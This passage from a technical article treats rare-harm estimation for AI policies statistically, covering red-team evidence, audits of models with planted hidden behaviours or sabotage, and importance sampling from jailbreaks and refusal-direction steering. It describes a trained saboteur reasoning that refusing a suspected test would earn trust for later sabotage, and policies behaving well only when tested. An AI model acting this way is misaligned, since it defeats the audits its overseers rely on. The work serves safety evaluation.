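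Wang and colleagues specify several exact ways to choose a conversation's questions at random. In one, each question must resemble the one before it. In another, the next question tends to move closer to the goal if the model has just answered and further away if it has refused. In a third, questions are chosen independently, and each has a 20% chance of having a jailbreak text put in front of it. For each goal and method, they draw 50 conversations, have GPT-4o judge whether any answer fulfilled the goal, and compute a 95% interval for the probability of harm.

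DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, with an interval of 0.721 to 0.935 for the typical cybercrime goal in the version with jailbreak texts. This corresponds to harm in 42 or 43 of the 50 conversations. Amazon's Nova Premier typically had no harmful conversations in the same test, and its upper limit was still 0.071. (The limit is nearer 3.7/n than 3/n because the interval allows for error on both sides.)

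If GPT-4o judged correctly, these intervals apply to all the conversations that the sampling rule could produce, the vast majority of which nobody tested. They bound s for one attack distribution, with a whole conversation as the unit, but they don't bound p. Even if D consisted entirely of such conversations, an upper limit of 0.071 would be about seven million times the 10^−8 in the quantilizer example.

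### What a failed search proves

Most red teams try something, study the answer and change their approach, rather than sampling from a distribution they have written down. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats even this kind of search as a distribution over inputs. The whole procedure, including its people, programs and chance decisions, has some probability of finding harm on each run. That probability can be small but above zero even if every run so far has failed.

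If a team repeats its whole search 20 times independently and always fails, the rule for clean samples puts the search's chance of success at no more than 14% per run. This alone doesn't put a limit on p. To learn about p, the team must also know how often the search succeeds on policies with a high p and on policies with a low p.

Kaur works out what a clean result is worth once someone knows these two rates. Write a for the probability that the search reports harm if p is high, and b for the probability that it does so if p is low. By Bayes' rule,

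odds of high p after a clean search = odds before × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the clean result barely changes the odds. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds.

Take the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and suppose that a model's rate of harm on such prompts is either 0.001 or 0.0005. If all 520 answers are harmless, the ratio is

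(0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77,

which is 0.375 bits. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

Suppose a search finds harm 90% of the time if p is high and 10% of the time if p is low. One clean run gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that p is low. It lowers the probability that p is high from 50% to 10%. A developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts sampled from D to get equally strong evidence that p is 0.0005 rather than 0.001. For rarer harm, where p is either 10^−7 or 10^−8, the developer would need about 24 million clean samples to match one clean run of a search with the same detection rates.

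A search with a high success rate can still provide weak evidence. If it reports harm 90% of the time when p is high and 85% of the time when p is low, five independent clean runs provide 2.9 bits of evidence that p is low. That is less than one clean run provides when the rates are 90% and 10%. Readers therefore need to know how often a red team's search reports harm when p is low, as well as how often its attacks succeed.

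By the same reasoning, a discovered failure can be evidence that the rate of harm is low. If the rate on the 520 prompts is either 1% or 0.5%, the higher rate predicts about five harmful answers and the lower one between two and three. Finding only one proves that the rate isn't zero, but that result is about seven times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as the paper admits, and anyone can check it. The weak point is the input rates of 90%, 85% and 10%, which Kaur chose for illustration and did not measure on any real search.

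Runs are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last answer, has completed one run, so a clean result counts once. A second run must start afresh, with another person or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, both runs may miss the same failures. If a search always finds nine kinds of failure out of ten and never finds the tenth, its success rate across policies can be 90%, but repeating it after a clean run adds no evidence.

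### Testing the search on planted failures

A red team can estimate a, its search's success rate when p is high, by running the search on models with deliberately planted failures. Kaur compares this to a positive control, a laboratory sample that should test positive. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models suitable for this but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

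Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest measurements in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct.

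The amount of searching also affects whether a problem is found. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found a planted goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%.

For each of these success rates, the table shows the most that one failed search could lower the odds of a planted failure. The last column assumes that the search never raises a false alarm, so the real reduction would be smaller.

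| Search | Success rate on planted failures | Odds after a clean search, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, agent that can only chat | 35.5% | 0.65 times the odds before |
| 56 models, agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% | 0.42 times |
| Easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% | 0.49 times |
| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% | 0.78 times |
| Hidden goal, one agent | 13% | 0.87 times |
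| Hidden goal, many agents pooled | 42% | 0.58 times |

None of these searches would change the odds by anything close to the factor of 1/9 in Kaur's example. On the hardest type of model, a clean search would change them about as little as the 520 clean prompts did.

The difference between the easiest and hardest types comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. The easiest learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. A developer doesn't know which type a natural failure would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training, in which case all of these success rates are too high for natural failures.

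The planted failures are also far too common to show how well red-teaming finds the rare failures that matter for a quantilizer. The hidden behaviours were frequent enough for Sheshadri and colleagues to measure them in 50 test scenarios per model. An agent that finds such a behaviour a third of the time may have almost no chance of finding one that appears in one ordinary input in ten million. A more relevant control would use a planted failure whose frequency under D is known and close to the p the designer wants to rule out.

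### How often a search flags a sound model

Measuring the other rate, b, requires models without the failure. *AuditBench* can't be used to measure it, since all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The agent also makes ten guesses whether or not it has found anything, so on a model whose faults nobody knows, someone would have to check all ten before concluding that the search found nothing.

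In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to read the results. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the damning transcripts didn't stand out among thousands of others.

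The audits caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms in the two cases without sabotage, but these samples are tiny. At 95% confidence, the results are compatible with a success rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. At those rates, a clean audit would raise the probability that sabotage had occurred. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did.

A false-alarm rate from one set of models may not hold for others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights (2026)* describes a scan of a model's weights for planted triggers. The scan raised no false alarms on clean models that shared one training recipe. It then wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed the false alarms, but the problem appeared only when the scan was tested on models from a different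 recipe.

Harmless models in a test may also be unusually easy to recognise as harmless. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)*, a team spent 40 person-hours looking for models that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging). It gave the three harmless models probabilities of 15%, 15% and 30% of sandbagging, so it raised no false alarms. The paper attributes the lack of false alarms partly to these models having no odd behaviours to distract the team, but real models have many such behaviours.

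### Policies that recognise tests

A policy may behave better when its input looks like a test. This lowers a, the chance of finding harm when p is high, without making ordinary use any safer. Suppose a search normally finds harm 90% of the time when p is high and 10% of the time when p is low. A clean run then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that p is low. If a policy with a high p recognises half of all searches and behaves well throughout them, a falls to 45%. With the low-p rate still at 10%, a clean run now provides only 0.71 bits. If the policy recognises nine searches in ten, a falls to 9%, which is below the low-p rate, so a clean run becomes very slight evidence that p is high.

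Planted failures don't correct for test recognition unless the planted model recognises tests as well as the real one does. Otherwise, as Kaur notes, the team's success rate at finding planted failures makes a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is. More runs may not help either, because all of the team's tests may share a feature that lets the policy recognise them and pass each time.

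One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs provides an example of such reasoning. In a test scenario, an employee ordered the model to release another AI system without permission. The model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the request was a test, and that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for later sabotage. It then checked the employee's claimed authority, found it false and refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. This model had learned from documents describing its sabotage, so this example doesn't show how often ordinary models reason this way.

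Plain sampling has the same weakness. The limit of 3/n holds only if the test inputs come from D. If a policy can distinguish them from real use, because the files are fake or no user ever replies, then 300 million samples without harm limit only its rate of harm on inputs that look like tests. Replayed real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

The Alignment Research Center argues that even a policy that deliberately hides its intentions will sometimes mistake a test for real use. It would then be very unlikely to cause harm in a test, but more likely than a harmless policy, which has no reason to attempt anything catastrophic. If it makes this mistake once in a million tests, a red team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

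## Reweighting attack inputs to estimate harm on ordinary inputs

Importance sampling uses results on attack inputs drawn from R, where harm is common, to estimate p, the average over D. The evaluator weights each harmful output by the probability of its input in ordinary use divided by that input's probability under R.

### The identity

Write R(x) for the probability that the attack procedure produces exactly the input x, just as D(x) is that input's probability in ordinary use. Then

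p = Σ D(x) · e(x)

= Σ R(x) · [D(x)/R(x)] · e(x)

= the average of w(x) · e(x) over inputs x drawn from R, where w(x) = D(x)/R(x).

The second line only multiplies and divides by R(x). The ratio w(x) is called the importance weight, and R, the distribution the evaluator samples from, is called the proposal distribution.

Nobody knows e(x), but one output per input is enough. Draw n inputs from R, let the policy answer each one once, and set c = 1 if the judge finds harm and c = 0 if not. The estimate of p is

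(1/n) · Σ w(x) · c, summed over the n attacks.

Since c equals 1 with probability e(x), each term averages p, and so does the whole estimate, which makes it unbiased. A single run can come out too high or too low, but the errors average out over many runs.

The derivation requires R(x) to be above zero for every input that ordinary users might send and that might lead to harm. If the procedure can never produce some harmful input, the sum omits that input's share of p, and the estimate is too low on average however many attacks the team runs. A simple way to meet this condition is to draw some of the inputs from D itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a mixture in which D supplies 10% to 50% of the inputs. When D supplies 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But the results will usually not include a route to harm that the mixture almost never samples.

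### A worked example

Suppose that one type of input makes up 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and leads to harm 20% of the time, and that nothing else leads to harm. The true p is 10^−5 × 0.2, or 2 × 10^−6. A red team has an attack generator that produces this type of input half the time, and it runs 1,000 attacks. About 500 of them are of the harmful type, and about 100 of those succeed. Each success has a weight of 10^−5/0.5, or 2 × 10^−5, so the estimate is

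100 × (2 × 10^−5) / 1,000 = 2 × 10^−6.

The success rate is 10%, which is 50,000 times p, but the reweighted estimate is right.

A weaker generator might produce the harmful type only 5% of the time. It would score about 10 successes in 1,000 attacks, each with a weight of 2 × 10^−4, and the estimate would again be 2 × 10^−6. The red team's skill changes the success rate but not the quantity being estimated. Skill does reduce noise, since the standard error is about 9.5% of p with the stronger generator and 31% with the weaker one. Plain sampling would need about 56 million outputs to match the precision of the stronger generator's 1,000 attacks. Those 1,000 attacks would be enough to rule out this policy for the quantilizer that needs p to be at most 10^−8, because the policy's p is 200 times that limit.

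The example gives one weight to a whole type of input, which is accurate only if attacks of that type are as likely to cause harm, on average, as ordinary inputs of the same type. The two rates may well differ, since rewording changed elicitation probabilities so much in the tests by Angell and colleagues. If the generator mostly produces wordings that work 20% of the time, while users' wordings work 0.02% of the time, the estimate is 1,000 times too high. Weighting each exact text by D(x)/R(x) avoids this error, because effective wordings that the generator produces much more often than users do get small weights.

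### The best distribution to sample from

The estimate settles quickly if w(x) · c varies little from one attack to the next. The variance of a single term is

Σ D(x)² · e(x) / R(x) − p².

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the variance of the reweighted estimate is smallest when R(x), the probability of drawing x as an attack input, is proportional to D(x) · √e(x). Here D(x) is the probability of x among ordinary inputs and e(x) is the probability that x leads to harm. If every input either always or never leads to harm, the best R is D restricted to the harmful inputs. Every attack then succeeds and has weight p, the overall probability of harm on ordinary inputs, so a single attack gives p exactly.

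The square root matters when outputs are random. Suppose two types of input each contribute 10^−6 to p. Type A has an ordinary probability of 10^−6 and always leads to harm, while type B has an ordinary probability of 10^−4 and leads to harm 1% of the time. Sampling in proportion to D(x) · e(x), which Kim and colleagues give as the ideal, would draw the two types equally often, but this is optimal only when outcomes are certain. The square-root rule draws type B ten times as often as type A, because only type B's results vary, and it needs about 40% fewer attacks for the same accuracy.

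Sampling from the ideal distribution requires already knowing e(x), but the distribution is still a useful target, and it differs from what a red team normally aims for. Uesato and colleagues note that the quickest way to find one failure is to try the input with the highest e(x) repeatedly, but this would be useless as a proposal distribution because it never produces any other input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) draws a similar contrast between estimation and adversarial training. An estimator should make all the harmful cases more likely by about the same factor. If it concentrates on a small subset of them, the rest turn up rarely and with enormous weights, which increases the variance.

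### Which attacks have usable probabilities

To reweight an attack, the evaluator has to know how likely the procedure was to produce it. Most red-teaming gives no way to calculate this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) observes that automated red-teaming shifts its sampling toward prompts that work, so its results have no probabilistic interpretation.

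| What the red team has | Can the evaluator calculate R(x)? |
|---|---|
| Prompts sampled from an attacker model, with every draw kept | Yes, by multiplying the token probabilities |
| Templates with blanks filled in at random | Yes, from the rule for filling the blanks |
| Prompts from an attacker model, with the weak ones thrown away | Only if the rule for discarding is exact and its effect on the probabilities is known |
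| Messages that people wrote | No |
| Edited or merged lists of attacks | No |
| A single prompt that a program optimised | No, or the probability is 1 and the procedure reaches nothing else |

An attacker model qualifies only under the settings the team used, because changing its temperature or instructions changes R(x). If the team limits the attacker to its most likely tokens, many texts have a probability of zero, and the condition on harmful inputs may fail. R(x) is harder to compute when the attacker reasons before it writes, because the probability of its final prompt is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that prompt. If the team updates the attacker partway through, it can keep the earlier prompts as long as it weights each one using R(x) from the version of the attacker that wrote it.

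Human attacks fail the test because nobody can say how likely an expert was to write a particular message. Editing a list of attacks makes the problem worse, since removing duplicates and failures changes the frequencies in a way that no one recorded. If D(x) is known, each successful human attack still adds to the lower bound on p described earlier. A team can also train an attacker model on human attacks, then sample from that model and reweight its prompts.

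In the extreme case, a deterministic program optimises a prompt and always ends at the same one, x, so R(x) = 1 and R is 0 for every other prompt. The reweighted estimate is then D(x) · e(x), which is that prompt's contribution to p and usually a tiny part of the total.

### The ordinary distribution needs probabilities too

The numerator of the weight is D(x), and no formula gives that probability for real users' messages. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that D can be any distribution that can be specified formally, such as the output of a generative model. An evaluator could therefore train a language model on real user messages and compute D(x) by multiplying its token probabilities. But small errors in those probabilities also multiply. If the model overestimates the probability of each token in a 100-token attack by 5%, the attack's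 weight will be about 130 times its correct value.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a D with exact probabilities. They filled the blanks in nine school maths templates with names and numbers, giving about 100,000 equally likely problems per template. The rare event was a wrong answer, not a harmful one. To find a proposal distribution, they ran ten rounds in which they drew problems, kept those the model got wrong, and shifted each blank's probabilities part of the way toward the values in those problems, counting each failure by its importance weight.

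The method works because failures cluster. On one template, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a single value, an area of 35. Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer samples than plain sampling to estimate the model's error rate on that template with the same precision. This was by far their largest gain. Most of the others were between 1 and 20 times.

The large gain also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined an error. They had the model answer each problem several times and counted an error only if the majority vote was wrong. For the same model and template, the gain was 156 with 16 votes, 2.75 with 8 and 1.06 with 4. Voting removes chance mistakes and leaves the problems that the model nearly always gets wrong, which are easy to concentrate on. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may help less with single answers. A harmful output from a reference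 policy is a single answer, and many harmful requests in the measurements by Angell and colleagues had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, so the gains for harm may be closer to 1.06 than to 156.

A D with exact probabilities can be very unlike ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by drawing 200 random numbers and mapping them to 40 tokens using a small language model's internal token representations. Anyone can reproduce this distribution, but its prompts don't resemble what people write. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often a prompt triggers a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, raising the length threshold in stages instead of reweighting. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 0.545 with D built from the model's own token representations and 0.0093 with D built from those of Qwen3-0.6B. Across their tests, switching the representations used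 to build D changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They say the figures are for comparing models under a common D and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

The estimates still depend on D when the text is more natural. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) replaced the random mapping with a language model that produces much more readable prompts. The estimates rose in some cases and fell in others, enough to change the comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These prompts still read like generic text rather than user requests.

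There is one way to use real traffic without knowing D(x). Uesato and colleagues assume only that they can draw from D cheaply. They train a program to predict the probability f(x) that an input leads to failure, draw inputs from D, and keep each one with probability √f(x). The kept inputs have a distribution proportional to D(x) · √f(x), so D(x) cancels in the weight:

w(x) = Z / √f(x), where Z is the average of √f over D.

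The evaluator can estimate Z from many ordinary inputs without running the policy on any of them. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as f(x) never gets too close to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid. They trained the predictor on earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often than the final one. For the humanoid, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to produce one fall, and a search guided by the predictor took 33. The predictor also made it practical to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably, which would otherwise have taken more resources than training the agent.

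A developer with a large log of conversations could similarly score each one with a predictor that takes little compute, then replay mainly the suspicious ones. But the log has to be large enough to contain the dangerous inputs. An input that arrives once in a hundred million conversations will probably be missing from a log of one million.

### Turning a gradient attack into a sampler

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, went further and built samplers from the search methods that attackers use. They used a single target token as a stand-in for harm. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the "harmful" event occurs when the target has the highest logit, meaning the model ranks it as the most likely next token. Below, M(x) is the target's logit on input x.

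Both methods use gradients. The gradient of M(x) estimates how much the target's logit would change if any token in the vocabulary were placed at any position in the input. An attacker uses these estimates to pick promising substitutions.

The simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), assumes that under D, the token at each position is independent of the others.

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal and compute the gradient for each.
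2. Average the gradients, which gives every token at every position a score s.
3. Multiply each token's ordinary probability by exp(s/T), where T is a temperature chosen in advance, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to one.
4. Repeat, because the scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores.
5. Run the model on inputs from the proposal and add up the weights of those that produce the target.

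The weight is easy to compute because it is the product of one factor per token. If the method raises a token's probability from 1% to 20%, that token contributes a factor of 0.05, and three such tokens together contribute 0.000125.

ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, no token is good or bad by itself, and adjusting each position separately achieves little. Wu and Hilton's other method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the input as a whole:

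R(x) is proportional to D(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs.

1. Start from an ordinary input and choose a position at random.
2. Use the gradient to propose a new token there, favouring tokens that should raise the target's logit.
3. Compare the old and new inputs. Accept the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of their R values, corrected for how likely the proposal step was to suggest this change and its reverse.
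4. Repeat many times. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to R(x).

MHIS takes its proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak attack that searches for substitutions that improve a prompt's score and ends with one strong prompt. MHIS instead follows a fixed rule that sometimes accepts a worse input and sometimes rejects a better one, so the relative probabilities of its inputs are known. The weight of an input x is then Z · exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M(x)/T) over D and can be estimated from ordinary samples. Because the walk starts from an ordinary input, the estimate is only approximately unbiased until the walk has settled.

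The temperature T sets how strongly either method favours high-scoring inputs. When T is very high, the proposal is almost the same as D and the method becomes plain sampling. A very low T concentrates the proposal on the few inputs with the highest scores, as an attack would, and the weights of all other harmful inputs become huge. The Alignment Research Center points out that a proposal of this form maximises the average score minus T times its KL divergence from D. Developers use the same kind of objective to keep a trained model near a reference policy. An attacker model trained with a KL penalty toward a model of ordinary users should therefore come close to MHIS's target distribution, and its token probabilities could be used to compute the weights.

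### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, each of which draws tokens independently. One distribution produced hexadecimal strings, another tokens from Python code ending in a colon, and another random English words. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, giving 6,144 probabilities to estimate.

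The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of about 2^16 model runs, or 65,536. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce the most common targets about 0.7 times on average and the rarest about 0.00007 times, so its estimates for the rarer targets would nearly always be zero.

To score an estimate, they used a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio r between the true probability and the estimate:

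loss = r − ln r − 1.

A correct estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate before scoring it, using a fitted curve, a·x^c + b. They chose the curve's constants by comparing estimates with the true probabilities of other targets.

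Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of the two versions of activation extrapolation clearly beat plain sampling. Of the importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't capture because it scores each token separately. The results also varied considerably among the eight input distributions.

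### What later tests found

The fitted curve was a serious weakness in the comparison. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a real evaluator doesn't have and is trying to find. They repeated the test on the same models and distributions without the curve, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

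For the rarest targets, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that produced the target, so they returned zero. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, both methods did worse than activation extrapolation on the hexadecimal and Python distributions at every model size. On the Python inputs with the four-layer model, the losses were 768 for ITGIS, 152 for MHIS and 34 for activation extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public code for activation extrapolation, which improved its results and may explain part of the reversal.

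An unbiased method can still return an estimate of zero in most runs. If a search finds the target event in only one run out of a hundred, the estimate from that run has to be about a hundred times too high for the average over all runs to be right. An evaluator who does only one run will most likely get zero and conclude that the event is impossible.

The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest events. For an event with a probability of 10^−9, the brute-force count is based on about four occurrences, and Parulekar and Liu put its relative standard error at about 48%. This error is much smaller than those of the estimation methods, but it affects scores on the rarest targets.

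MHIS has not scaled well so far. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick check that discards unpromising substitutions before running the model. This cut running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with about the same accuracy. On GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, both the original and faster versions gave estimates far from the truth. They suspect that the estimates are too low because a walk with such a small budget rarely reaches the inputs that matter.

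The test setting is also much simpler than the problem a quantilizer's designer faces. ITGIS is defined only for inputs whose tokens are independent, and the tokens in real messages aren't. Wu and Hilton's models always output their top-ranked token, so every elicitation probability was 0 or 1, whereas a reference policy samples its outputs. The Alignment Research Center adds that a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or a series of actions. A judge may recognise such behaviour only once it is complete. In that case there is no single logit to raise by following the gradient, so the evaluator has to find another score that rises as an input gets closer to causing harm.

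## Using an attacked or altered copy of the policy to sample harmful outputs

Because a reference policy samples its outputs, it can cause harm even on an input that it usually answers safely. To measure this, an evaluator fixes the input x and estimates its elicitation probability, e(x). The importance sampling identity still holds, with outputs in place of inputs. The evaluator needs a proposal distribution that often produces harmful answers to x and whose probabilities can be computed. The simplest candidate is the policy itself under attack.

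### An attack prompt as a proposal

Write x′ for an adversarial version of the input, such as the same request inside a jailbreak.

1. Give the policy x′ and draw an output y.
2. Multiply the token probabilities to get π(y|x′), the probability of this output under the attack.
3. Feed the same text to the policy as an answer to the ordinary input x, and multiply the token probabilities again to get π(y|x). This step needs no new sampling.
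4. Have the judge decide whether y is harmful, and set c = 1 if so and c = 0 if not.
5. Average w · c over all outputs, where w = π(y|x)/π(y|x′).

Suppose the policy starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 10^−5, and a jailbreak raises this to 0.5. Once the policy starts to comply, the jailbreak doesn't affect how it continues, and the result is harmful 80% of the time. The true e(x) is 10^−5 × 0.8, or 8 × 10^−6.

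Of 1,000 outputs under the jailbreak, about 500 comply and about 400 are harmful. The continuation has the same probability under both prompts and cancels, so each harmful output has a weight of 10^−5/0.5, or 2 × 10^−5. The estimate is

400 × (2 × 10^−5) / 1,000 = 8 × 10^−6.

The estimate's standard error is about 4% of the true value. Sampling directly from the reference policy would require about 83 million outputs to be as precise, and 1,000 of those outputs would have less than a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

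The best proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same relative proportions as the policy does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that other proposals can have higher variance than plain sampling.

The attack with the highest success rate may therefore be a poor proposal. Many jailbreaks have the model play a character, so its answers open in that character's voice. The policy would almost never write such an opening without the jailbreak, even when it complies, so these outputs get weights close to zero. If they make up 99% of the successes, the estimate in the example depends on about four outputs. A less successful attack that produces ordinary-sounding answers would be more useful.

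An attack that forces the first words of the answer samples only the harm that follows those words. If the policy has ten ways to start complying and the attacker forces one, the estimate leaves out the harm that follows the other nine. The attack would work very well if the policy always started complying with the same words. Every output would then have the same weight, which is the probability that the policy writes those words without the attack.

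*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses the two-prompt method for a harmless purpose. A language model writes programs under a prompt that includes examples of what the program should do. Each program that fits the examples gets a weight equal to its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the prompt with examples. The weights are approximate because the paper leaves the model's reasoning and the sampling temperature out of both probabilities. They performed about as well as exact weights, but the paper rescales them to add up to one, which cancels any error common to all of them. An estimate of e(x) uses the weights without rescaling, so a common error would remain in the estimate.

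These steps estimate e(x) for one input. To estimate p, the evaluator can draw many inputs from D and average their estimates. If the inputs come from an attack distribution R instead, the evaluator also has to multiply each estimate by the input's weight, D(x)/R(x), before averaging. Multiplying this weight by the one already applied to the outputs compounds the noise from both.

### How weights grow with the length of the output

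In the worked example, the jailbreak has no effect once the policy has started to comply. A real jailbreak is likely to change the probability of every later token slightly, and these small changes can compound because the weight is a product with one factor per token.

Suppose the attack raises each token's log-probability by 0.1 nats on average. Over 300 tokens this adds up to 30 nats, a factor of e^30, or about 10^13, so a typical harmful output has a weight smaller by that factor than in the example. The estimator is still unbiased, because a few outputs have weights large enough to make up for the tiny ones, but the attacked policy hardly ever produces them. If the differences are independent from token to token and roughly bell-shaped, 1,000 samples will usually give an estimate several hundred thousand times too low. In the example, the evaluator would report something like 10^−11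 instead of 8 × 10^−6.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the growth when tokens are independent. The average squared weight, which determines the variance, is

(1 + χ²₁) · (1 + χ²₂) · … · (1 + χ²_L),

where L is the number of tokens and χ² is the average squared difference between a token's probability ratio and 1. The average weight is always 1, so if the average squared weight is 20, it takes about 20 samples to bring the standard error of the average weight down to 100%. The table gives the average squared weight when χ² is the same for every token.

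| χ² per token | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 20 | 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 9 × 10^12 | 10^130 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^12 | 10^124 | 10^1242 |

A proposal that works well for a 300-token chat answer can therefore be useless for an AI agent that writes 30,000 tokens. Reasoning also makes outputs longer. For a reasoning model, Angell and colleagues propose computing the weight from the reasoning and the answer together, even if the judge reads only the answer. But a longer input adds no factors to the product, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, so the attack prompt can be as long as the evaluator likes.

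Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it reuses outputs from an older version of a model. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), the standard remedy is to correct each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't give a probability. In the worked example, only the token at which the policy starts to comply has a ratio far from 1. The average ratio over 300 tokens would be almost exactly 1, so the estimate would be about 0.4, the attack's success rate.

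A sounder remedy is to weight fewer tokens. If the judge can recognise harm from the opening of an answer, the evaluator can stop there and use only the opening's ratio. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proves that this ratio has a lower variance than the whole output's ratio whenever the two distributions still differ after the opening. If the judge needs the full answer, the evaluator can use the attack only for the opening and sample the rest from the ordinary policy, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

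### A steered copy

Angell and colleagues use this second idea, but alter the model instead of the prompt. They used the method below to get the estimates for reworded requests described earlier.

1. **Steering.** They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often, and no training is needed.
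2. **Mixing.** At each token, they blend the steered copy's probabilities with the original model's, giving the original a share α.
3. **Switching back.** After a set number of tokens, the original model takes over and finishes the answer.
4. **Choosing the settings.** They search for the best combination of steering strength, mixing share and switching point.

Mixing and switching both limit the weights. If α is 0.2, the proposal gives every token at least a fifth of its original probability, so no token's ratio can exceed 5. If sampling switches back to the original model after 10 tokens, no output's weight can exceed 5^10, or about 10 million. Without the switch, the limit for a 300-token output would be 5^300, or about 10^210.

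Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. Using a tenth of the requests, they sample outputs under many random combinations of settings and give each harmful output its importance weight. They then pick the combination under which the weighted harmful outputs have the highest average log-probability. This combination is the closest, in KL divergence, to the ideal proposal that produces only harmful outputs. The search takes little compute because the same outputs can be scored under every combination. They use the chosen settings for all requests.

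Stronger steering makes the copy produce harmful outputs more often but moves it further from the original policy, so the strongest setting isn't the best one. For every model examined, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the fixed steering strengths tested.

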